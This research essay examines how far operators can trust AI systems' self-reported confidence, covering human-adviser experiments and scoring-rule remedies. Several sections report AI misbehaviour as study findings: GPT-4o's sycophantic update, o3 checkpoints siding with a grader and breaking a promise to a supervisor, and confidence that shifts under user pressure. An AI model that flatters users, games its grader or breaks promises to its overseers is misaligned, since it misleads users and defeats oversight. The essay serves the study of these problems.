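The researchers also found no dependable remedy. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the total, had little effect on the therapist. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking reports, but the trained model then steered users away from booking. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour. But every user was simulated, and the researchers chose the tasks because they expected such problems, so we cannot tell from the experiments how often real feedback has this effect.

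### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

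Before release, tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured much the same approval that had helped cause it.

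By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

For a regular user, this was mainly a change between versions. OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so a user's experience from March could mislead them when they asked for advice on 26 April. The model may also have adjusted to individual users, as OpenAI found that stored memories of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI's accounts concern flattery and emotional validation, and do not establish that the update changed how confidently GPT-4o described its own accuracy.

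### What a model has learned about its grader

A model trained on ratings may acquire habits that raters liked. It may also learn to represent what the grader wants and act on that. If so, its behaviour should change when its information about the grader changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this prediction with versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a training run without safety training. The run was meant to improve capabilities, so the results are more about graders in general than about user approval.

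The researchers made two copies of each saved version and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other's stated the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = share using double marks when the grader prefers them − share using double marks when users prefer them

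If the shares were 80% and 30%, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. It matters that the two preferences conflict, because a model might otherwise write what the grader likes, assuming that users like it too. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

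A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the rates at which it did so:

| Documents seen in training | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
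| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Someone who tested only the late copy in the bottom row would see it keep 91% of its promises, while a copy of the same version with different documents kept 13%. A good record under one supposed grader is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave under another. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and the increase was clearer on some of them than on others.

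The behaviour depended on a supposed grader rather than on the operator, so it does not yet count as responsive presentation. It would count if a model treated the operator's approval as the grade, but the experiment did not test this.

### Does stated confidence follow the user's reaction?

Several measurements from 2026 differ on whether a model's stated confidence rises or falls when a user doubts or agrees with it. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used simulated users who asked a question again, confirmed the model's answer, or disputed it and offered another. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user had supplied the right answer and accuracy was rising. Confidence seemed to follow the number of turns rather than the evidence.

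*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that short critical, approving or irrelevant remarks all raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its link with the model's internal probabilities. Asking the model to make the two match did not significantly help. If praise and criticism both raise stated confidence, tone affects it, but not in the way a simple tendency to seek approval would predict.

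*Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on spatial and physical problems with images. After other parties argued with a model, its average stated confidence changed by at most 7.9 percentage points in any condition, even where many answers changed.

Models may change their answers when a user questions them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and false objections changed 15% to 34%. The user's tone can matter too. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that 103 of 106 models agreed more often with a suggestion ending in "maybe?" than with one ending in "right?", by an average of 27 percentage points. Part of this difference may come from the words' meaning, since a model can accept that either of two options might be better.

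A steady confidence figure does not protect the operator when the model changes its answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always reports 98% confidence. One operator accepts its first answers, while another disputes every answer by proposing a wrong alternative. If the model then changes a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, the second operator's final answers are right only 64% of the time. Both operators see the same 98%, but their success rates differ because of how they reacted, so the second operator's record partly measures the operator's own mistakes.

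A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a test in which models estimated how likely each of four mutually exclusive options was to be correct. The estimates should total 100%, but they totaled roughly 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. An operator who presents a chatbot's answer as their own and asks for a second opinion may therefore get a lower confidence estimate for the same answer.

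### Evidence against a general effect

A model may agree with a user for reasons other than pleasing them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader checking facts would see it. A user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions. A habit of treating claims in the prompt as evidence fits this result better than a strategy for pleasing the user does. Training on user approval could still have strengthened that habit.

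An agreeable system also won't necessarily misreport its own work. A chatbot that praises every business plan could still report accurately which of its programs had failed their tests. In *Geometric Parrots*, stated confidence stayed near 98% even when answers changed under pressure. However, a confidence figure that hardly changes doesn't help users judge which answers are reliable.

Training can make a model's confidence more informative. Tran cites Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to express calibrated confidence in words, and notes that suitable prompts also help, especially for models trained with human feedback. Training can also directly correct a preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising above the original model's level while changing the results of training as little as possible.

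Good average calibration can hide problems. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that a model's confidence did not consistently fall after it expressed doubt in its own reasoning. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found that calibration became much worse after a persuasive follow-up message, and that in many cases where internal confidence rose, the answer had changed from right to wrong. Developers who train a model to give calibrated confidence therefore also need to measure its calibration after users object, agree or propose another answer.

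## What people can learn about a biased or unreliable adviser

An operator working with a badly calibrated model may still learn to correct for it. The best evidence comes from *Learning to Trust*, in which ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers gave 200 people an AI whose confidence was accurate, too high, too low or reversed.

On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. They got feedback immediately and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time, so accepting every answer was no better than guessing.

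| Confidence signal | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as people with the standard one. Li and Steyvers describe what they learned with a simple equation, in which log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

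log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the confidence figure. Both change after each trial, depending on how surprising the result was. In the overconfident group, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose to nearly 3. A person with those values would at first expect an answer given with 50% confidence to be right 65% of the time, but by the end only 13% of the time. The same person would come to trust 90% confidence more than at first, so the group learned to discount middling figures and rely on high ones rather than becoming more suspicious of every figure.

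Reversed confidence was harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. According to the fitted model, these people ended up ignoring the confidence figure, although they could have done well by treating high confidence as low and low confidence as high.

The experiment made learning easy in several ways. Even the distorted signals separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of answers correctly. Typical confidence differed by about 40 points between right and wrong answers, compared with only 14 points for the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on mathematics questions in their game. Participants also got feedback on the answers they rejected, which operators who take over by hand usually don't get.

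Each signal followed a fixed rule, whatever the participant did. The results therefore support the claim that people can correct for constant distortion, but they don't show whether people can correct for distortion that responds to them.

Even when an adviser follows a fixed rule, people may not make the best use of what they learn. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) found that people adjusted to an adviser's characteristics within about the first third of a block of trials, but still weighted the advice less well than they could have.

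### Learning with and without the right answers

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how reliable a language model is by talking to it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. For one question, they chose whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

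The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, using false statements if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The main measure was how many participants adopted its answer in that conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Participant's view of the last question | Adviser always right before | Half right | Never right |
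|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (106 students) | Yes | Confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third (97 students) | No | Confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth (140 adults) | Yes | Confident | 90% | 55% | – |

People who got feedback relied less on an adviser with a worse record. The record made no detectable difference to people who got no feedback, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the best test of feedback because people were randomly assigned to get it or not, while the first and second experiments took place at different times.

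Feedback also made people easier to mislead when the adviser's behavior changed. In the third experiment, the last conversation was always about a question the participant had answered correctly, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Participants' average confidence in their correct answers was 95%, but two thirds of those who had just seen the adviser proved right four times gave up their answer. They had learned accurately from the adviser's record, but it no longer behaved the same way. A system that built up a reputation in order to exploit it would benefit from this kind of learning.

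Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models mostly starts high and falls when people see errors. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and it did not do significantly better after a good record. The third experiment fits this conclusion less well, because a model with a good record persuaded far more people when feedback had confirmed that record.

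In a medical experiment, people also failed to learn how accurate an AI was when they weren't given the correct answers. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Participants never saw the true diagnoses. They could earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, but their estimates didn't get closer to the AI's real performance as they saw more cases.

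### What conversation adds

In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line hint that gave only the supposedly correct answer to another 217 students. Overall, 17% of people adopted the hinted answer on the last question, compared with 42% after a conversation. With feedback, people also followed hints more often when the source had a good record. 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, compared with 6% for a source that had always been wrong. The main test found no sign that a source's record mattered more in conversation than with hints. The model's arguments seem to have made it more persuasive, on top of any effect of what people had learned about its reliability.

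Conversation helped people recognise some false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the model adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. For hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. But resisting a false claim didn't make people more sceptical in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

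This protection also depended on how confident people were in their own answers. Across all four experiments, the model's advantage when arguing for the truth was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. People often consult an AI about things they are unsure of, where they would have little of this protection. High confidence was also unreliable, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

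People sometimes judged the adviser more accurately without making better use of its advice. In the second experiment, they rated the model that had always been right as making fewer errors, but followed it no more than the others. In the first, people rated the reliability of the model that had always been wrong at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still adopted its next answer. They were already unsure of that question, so about 40% might have switched by chance.

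People were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. Those who had seen the model fail every time rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely. The distinction matters for prediction because an adviser that lacks knowledge will probably keep failing on similar questions, while one trying to mislead may not.

The fourth experiment compared the model with human advisers, who argued for assigned answers in the same way. A good record raised the model's success rate from 55% to 90%, but human advisers succeeded about half the time whatever their record. One explanation from Jones and colleagues is that people expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, so they treat a machine's past as a better guide to its future. If so, people make the same assumption about machines as the classic theory of trust does. The other explanation is that the humans argued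 badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model.

The researchers fixed which answer the models would defend, but the models could adapt their arguments to what people wrote. Flattery in the opening message was associated with greater success, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so it may not have been the cause. GPT-4.5, the older of the two models, sometimes conceded under pressure, mostly when it was defending a false answer against someone who disagreed. GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, did not concede in any of 702 conversations. A person who argued back could therefore get different advice from one who didn't, but no experiment varied how responsive the model was or tested whether people learned to allow for it.

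### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

When people can't find out whether an adviser was right, they can still see whether it agreed with them. This is useful evidence if the two judge independently. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, on a question with two options they agree with probability

a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate adviser on 54%. The agreement rate understates how accurate both advisers are, but ranks them correctly. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people improve on this estimate by giving more weight to questions they are sure about. Disagreement is strong evidence against an adviser when you are certain of your answer, but means little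 when you are guessing.

In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard advice from four virtual advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Only one adviser in each pair had well-calibrated confidence. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual trials. In both groups, the more accurate and better-calibrated advisers had more influence. The groups did not differ significantly, but with only 23 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

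Jones and colleagues' findings only appear inconsistent with this result, because their design removed agreement as a cue to accuracy. Each participant had answered half of the first four questions wrong, and the model agreed with them on half, however accurate it was. Participants therefore could not tell an adviser that was always right from one that was always wrong by counting agreements. People in the dots experiment also had 500 trials to learn from, while those in Jones and colleagues' study had five conversations.

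Agreement is a misleading sign of accuracy when an adviser adapts to the listener's opinion. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time consults an adviser that repeats their answer on 90% of questions, chosen at random, and contradicts it on the rest. This adviser is right only 66% of the time, but it agrees with the person far more often than an independent adviser that is right 80% of the time. If the person judges by agreement, they will choose the worse adviser, and further experience will make them more confident in that choice.

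Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment created a similar conflict with another 46 people. The program determined when each adviser agreed based on whether the participant's first answer was right. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, and it shared most of the participant's mistakes. Without feedback, people rated the advisers who agreed more often as more competent. Accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it had a small effect on how far the advice moved people's answers. With feedback, the ratings depended mainly on accuracy, but agreement still raised them somewhat.

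In the third experiment, three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed more when the participant was sure and another agreed more when the participant was unsure. Without feedback, participants were influenced most by the adviser who backed their confident answers, though its lead over the adviser who backed their unsure answers was not statistically clear. With feedback, participants gave their highest ratings to the adviser who backed their unsure answers. That adviser was in fact more useful, because its advice repeated less of what they already believed.

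A chatbot that tends to endorse whatever its user believes would do well by this standard. If users also mention how sure they are, it could use that information to agree when agreement would raise their trust most. If users asked for its answer before giving their own opinion, its agreement would be more informative, but this would not help with opinions they had already expressed.

### Advisers who want to be chosen

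The advisers in these experiments took account of people's opinions, but not of whether people trusted them. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) studied human advisers who could see whether people trusted them and change how confident they sounded.

In their game, a client looks for a coin in a black or a white urn. Two advisers briefly see a grid of black and white squares, whose proportions give the chance that the coin is in each urn. At the start of each round, the client picks which adviser to follow, and both advisers see the choice. Each adviser then recommends an urn, with one of five levels of confidence. Everyone sees the advice and the outcome before the next round.

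About 120 people played the adviser online, in a laboratory or in a brain scanner, with algorithms as the client and the rival. On average they sounded more confident than the evidence justified, and they exaggerated slightly more when the client had ignored them than when it had chosen them. They exaggerated most when they had recently done better than the rival but the client still preferred the rival. Only the online players earned more for being chosen, so money alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

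People then played the game with each other in sixteen groups of three. Advisers again sounded most confident when the client ignored them despite their better record. *Blend in or stand out* (2022) later used a similar task and also replicated earlier results.

In an invented example, the evidence makes the black urn 70% likely, the chosen adviser reports 72%, and the ignored one reports 80%. A client who prefers confident advisers will switch. The newly chosen adviser then becomes more cautious and the ignored one more emphatic, which gives the client a reason to switch back even though neither adviser's ability has changed.

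A client could correct for this by recording separately how well each adviser's confidence predicted their accuracy when they were chosen and when they were ignored. But the same correction wouldn't work for every adviser, because about a third showed the opposite pattern and sounded more confident when the client had chosen them. This pattern was more common among advisers who worried about others' disapproval, though the link was weak. The client would have to learn how each adviser responded to being chosen or ignored, as well as how accurate they were.

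Hertz and colleagues found that advisers' confidence can depend on the listener's trust even when no one has told the advisers to adjust it. Their results are weaker evidence on whether listeners can learn to correct for this, because the analysis concerned the advisers. The 16 human clients chose between advisers about as often as the algorithm would have, but the researchers did not measure whether the clients noticed the changes in confidence.

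### Paying to check

If people lack feedback, designers can give them more. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that gives a recommendation and a signal of its uncertainty. The user can accept the recommendation or pay to verify it. In a pilot with 180 people, giving users feedback on each item and scoring their decisions by a rule made them verify more. Arghal and colleagues report that these changes also roughly halved how often users accepted wrong recommendations without checking.

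Checking a system's answer can reveal whether the system was right, which is an advantage over doing the task by hand. If a user loses 10 points for an unnoticed error and 1 point for each check, checking raises the expected score whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. A user who also wants to learn about the system might check some answers even when the chance of an error seems lower.

People may have accepted fewer wrong recommendations without learning which ones to doubt. Someone who checked twice as many recommendations would also accept fewer wrong ones, but would check more right ones too. The pilot changed users' feedback and scoring together, so its results can't show how much either would achieve alone. The rule behind the assistant's signals stayed the same.

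### The missing experiment

Few experiments have combined an adviser that responds to trust with a person who is trying to learn what its reports are worth.

| Experiment | What the advice depended on | Did it respond to trust? | Did the experiment measure learning by the person advised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Trust* | Whether the answer was right | No | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues | A fixed assignment, with arguments free to adapt | Not by design | Yes |
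| Pescetelli and Yeung, first experiment | Whether the answer was right | No | Yes |
| Pescetelli and Yeung, second and third | The person's answer, its accuracy or their confidence | No | Yes |
| Hertz and colleagues | The evidence and the client's choice of adviser | Yes | No |
| Doula and colleagues | A fixed signalling rule | No | Only through changes in checking |

Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant adapted to people's trust, and people saw the right answers. But it adapted its explanations to help them, its confidence figure followed a fixed rule, and the experiment tested whether people made better decisions. The language model in the Confidence Game exaggerated more to operators who trusted it, but those operators were simulated.

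A direct test could use the system that displays "sure" or "unsure" before each task. People would choose between handing over the task and doing it by hand, and would earn money for good results. For one group, the labels would follow a fixed rule. For a second group, each time a person chose to do a task by hand, the system would display "sure" on the next few tasks, whatever its real chance of success. Each person in a third group would see the same tasks and labels as a partner in the second, but their own choices would not affect the labels.

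Comparing the second and third groups would be the most informative. Their labels would be equally unreliable overall, so any difference in trust or earnings would have to come from the link between a person's refusals and what the system displayed. Comparing either group with the first would not isolate this link, because their less informative labels would make the task harder even for someone who understood them perfectly.

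The experimenters could also vary the feedback, telling some people the result of every task, as in *Learning to Trust*, and others only the results of tasks they handed over to the system. The second condition is closer to most real work and would show whether people stop using the system before they have seen enough to understand it.

To test whether people realise that their own behaviour affects how often "sure" is right, researchers could ask them to predict how often it would be right over the next 20 tasks if they accepted every one, and how often if they refused half. The system could then run both cases to check their predictions. Asking only how often "sure" had been right would not be enough, because someone could answer accurately without realising that they had affected the figure.

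Telling half of the participants in advance that the system might respond to their refusals would help separate the possible difficulty of suspecting a response from that of working out what it is. Three hundred tasks would allow several dozen observations of each label under different patterns of use. Participants in *Learning to Trust* finished 50 trials in about nine minutes, so 300 tasks would take just under an hour at that pace.

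## What trust could rest on besides a track record

Learning how a system responds to its operator could take hundreds of tasks, even if people are good at it. Researchers have instead suggested restoring the conditions that the classic theory needs, rewarding systems for accurate reports, basing trust on how a system works and what it is for, treating trust as a relationship, or no longer making trust the aim.

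### Checking tasks at random

An operator's own record leaves out the tasks they chose not to hand to the system, and their behaviour may have influenced the reports in it. An independent checker could instead pick tasks at random, have the system attempt each one whether or not the operator would have handed it over, and find out whether the system was right. This record would also cover tasks the operator would have withheld, though for a pump or a car the checker would have to run those tasks in a simulator.

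To tell whether "sure" means 90% or 75%, the checker could count failures and conclude that it means 75% if there are enough of them:

| "Sure" tasks checked | Failures needed to conclude 75% | Chance of condemning a 90% label | Chance of passing a 75% label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 18% | 10% |
| 65 | 11 | 6% | 4% |
| 120 | 20 | 2% | 1% |

With 65 tasks labelled "sure", the checker is wrong about one time in twenty either way. Only half of the tasks in the example have that label, so the checker needs about 130 tasks in all. Someone who checks one task in twenty would have to wait for 2,600 tasks, by which time an update may have changed the system.

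If "sure" means 90% before a refusal and 75% after it, a single figure would average the two, so the checker needs 65 tasks in each condition. The checker can find out more quickly whether the labels depend on the operator, without knowing the right answers, by running the same task twice, once with a history of acceptances and once with a history of refusals, and comparing the labels. If the system relabels half of its "unsure" tasks after a refusal, and this changes a quarter of all labels, the checker has a 96% chance of seeing at least one change in 11 pairs. A language model's reports also vary by chance, so the checker would have to run each task many times and compare rates. The test would also have to look like ordinary use, since the copies of o3 kept or broke their promises depending on what they had learned about their grader.

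Designers can also fix the reporting rule in advance. This is easy for a dashboard lamp but hard for a chatbot, whose reports depend on everything the user has written. One solution is to have a separate component produce the confidence figure without access to the conversation. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with a similar arrangement, in which a second model received only a question and the first model's solution, and was trained to estimate the chance that the solution was right. Its estimates were off by about 7 percentage points on average for the kind of question it had trained on, compared with 37 for the first model's own stated confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the errors were 24 and 46 points respectively.

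The main objection to independent checking is that somebody has to establish the right answers, which is expensive for a medical diagnosis and may be impossible for career advice. People may also ignore the results. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

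### Rewarding accurate reports

If exaggeration pays, one remedy is to change what pays. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the forecast and the outcome, and it is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the error:

penalty = (reported chance − outcome)²

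The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The table compares this with a penalty equal to the error itself, for a system with a 75% chance of success.

| Reported chance | Average squared penalty | Average plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.210 | 0.450 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under the squared penalty the system does best by reporting 75%, while under the plain penalty it does best by claiming certainty.

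Damani and colleagues trained a language model with a reward of 1 for each right answer, minus the Brier penalty. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 3 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 50%, no better than chance, to 69%. On unfamiliar questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 points, about half the gap after ordinary training.

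The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence can get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a small model this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), and it got almost every question wrong.

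Doubling the Brier penalty can have a similar effect on hard questions. If a model has a chance p of being right and reports it accurately, its average reward is then p − 2p(1 − p). At p = 30% this is −0.12, so the model does better by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which earns a reward of 0. On the hardest questions in a modified version of HotpotQA, the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 21% to 10%. It cut accuracy nearly to zero on one set of mathematics problems but had little effect on another. With the single penalty, the average reward is p², which is never negative, and accuracy on the hardest HotpotQA questions stayed at 20%.

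In these experiments, a program marked every answer, but in use the adviser's report may determine which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose an adviser thinks that controller A has a 60% chance of handling a job and controller B a 10% chance. The operator uses whichever gets the higher figure, and only that forecast is scored. If the adviser is honest, the operator picks A and the average penalty is 0.24. If the adviser reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the operator picks B and the average penalty falls to 0.09, because B's failure is easy to predict. A rule meant to reward accuracy therefore gives the adviser a reason to recommend the controller that will probably fail. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) makes the general point that an ordinary proper scoring rule does not produce truthful reports when only one option's outcome can be observed.

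If the checker chooses at random which forecasts to score, and can test either controller, the adviser gains nothing by steering the operator towards an easy forecast.

Scoring an adviser's reported probabilities doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate if the adviser also benefits from the operator's decision. Suppose a system earns a fee of 0.1 for each task it gets, and the operator hands over any task for which it reports at least an 80% chance of success. Under the Brier score, overstating the chance adds an average penalty equal to the square of the overstatement. Reporting 80% instead of 60% therefore adds a penalty of 0.04, which is less than the fee. If the score counted three times as much, the penalty would be 0.12, which exceeds the fee, but reporting 80% instead of 75% would still add less than 0.01. Giving the score more weight narrows the range of tasks for which the system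 gains by exaggerating, but never eliminates it, because the penalty for a small exaggeration near the threshold is so small.

The system may also influence how its report is marked, for example if another language model does the marking and finds the report persuasive. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice may influence a decision but "must not write its own answer key". He proves that an adviser will report faithfully if

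γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more the adviser expects to be paid for an honest report than for any other, when the marking is independent. D is the adviser's interest in the decision, L is how much the payment can vary with the mark, and ε is how much the report can change the probabilities of different marks.

With γ = 3, L = 10 and ε = 5%, the condition holds if D is below 2. Doubling the payments doubles both γ and L, so the condition then holds for any D below 4. But if ε is 20%, 2Lε is 4, which exceeds γ, and the condition still fails after doubling because 2Lε becomes 8 and γ becomes 6. Higher payments can therefore outweigh an interest in the decision, but not influence over the marking. If half of all payments instead depend on a random audit that the report can't affect, ε falls to 10% and, at the original payments, the condition holds for any D below 1. But Della Penna warns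 that outside tests cannot certify that the influence is small when marks can take many forms, so the marking process itself has to prevent it.

Reports can also change the outcomes they predict. A driver who sees a low confidence figure may watch the road more closely and prevent the failure. Proper scoring rules are usually designed on the assumption that this doesn't happen, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when reports do affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score is generally inaccurate, often by more than 5 to 10% in their simulations. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can design rules that make the error arbitrarily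 small if the report's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

### Judging a system by its process and purpose

In Lee and See's theory, operators can base trust on a system's performance, but also on how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). They cite research on close relationships in which trust based on a partner's motives was less fragile than trust based only on reliability. Knowing a system's purpose could also tell an operator what to expect in situations where the system has no track record, including a large future task for which a strategic system might be preserving its reputation.

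The value of evidence about a system's purpose depends on its source. Suppose an operator thinks there is an 80% chance that a system serves their interests. If every system claims to do so, whether or not it does, the claim leaves the estimate at 80%. If an outside inspection passes 90% of the systems that serve the operator's interests and 30% of those that don't, a pass would raise the estimate to 92%. A system that adapts the confidence it displays to the operator could also adapt its description of its own purpose.

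Lee and See's examples from human trust suggest better sources of trust. People trust engineers they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. Lee and See also cite a study in which people whose roles had been defined by a binding contract trusted each other substantially less after the contract was removed. For an AI system, comparable evidence would include who pays the provider and for what, what the training rewarded, and whether the provider must compensate operators for failures. An operator can learn these things without asking the system.

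Evidence about process can be stronger still. If the circuit that lights a car's amber lamp has no input from the driver-facing camera, the steering wheel or the on-off switch, the lamp cannot respond to signs of the driver's trust. A mechanic can establish this for every driver and every road by inspecting the wiring, whereas any number of test drives might miss a rare response. Explanations are weaker evidence unless the operator can check them. A driver can compare the lane edges on a display with the road, but a doctor who reads an assistant's reasons against a diagnosis can't tell whether they were selected because of the doctor's trust rating.

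The main difficulty is that inspecting a language model is much harder than inspecting a circuit. Lee and See could treat a machine's purpose as its designers' purpose because the designers specified what it did. Training on approval can produce habits that no designer wanted, such as GPT-4o's flattery, so even a sincere statement of the developer's intentions doesn't establish what the model does. The statement may still help testers decide what to look for.

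### Trust as a relationship

John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review, has since argued for a different aim. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) propose supporting a continuing process of trusting, through what they call responsivity, rather than maximising or calibrating trust. They write that most research has tried to calibrate people's trust and has neglected how people and increasingly capable automation influence each other. They see the operator as a "co-operator", and think that a system's ability to respond and to resolve conflicting goals may matter more for design than its reliability.

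Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, define responsivity as how well a machine anticipates and does what would help with the current goals as the situation changes. A fast answer that interrupts someone at a bad moment would score poorly on responsivity. Calibration doesn't capture this, because an operator can have an accurate opinion of a system that is a nuisance to work with.

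Responsivity also differs from responsive presentation, which requires only that reports depend on the operator, whether or not the dependence is useful. The tone for an operator who ignores "unsure" has both properties, while the label that becomes uninformative after a refusal is responsive presentation that helps no one working with the system.

Chiou and Jessica Lee found no existing instrument for assessing responsivity in human-machine systems and set out to develop one. Their team listed 15 issues that could affect an operator's trust and grouped them into five draft criteria:

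| Criterion | What it asks of the machine |
|---|---|
| Ability | Has the resources for the task and gives timely notice when it doesn't |
| Human-centred | Anticipates a person's needs and notices when they miss a signal |
| Collaboration | Makes clear who does what and takes initiative when appropriate |
| Contextualisation | Monitors its surroundings, feedback and its own capabilities |
| Prioritisation | Puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with the person's own |

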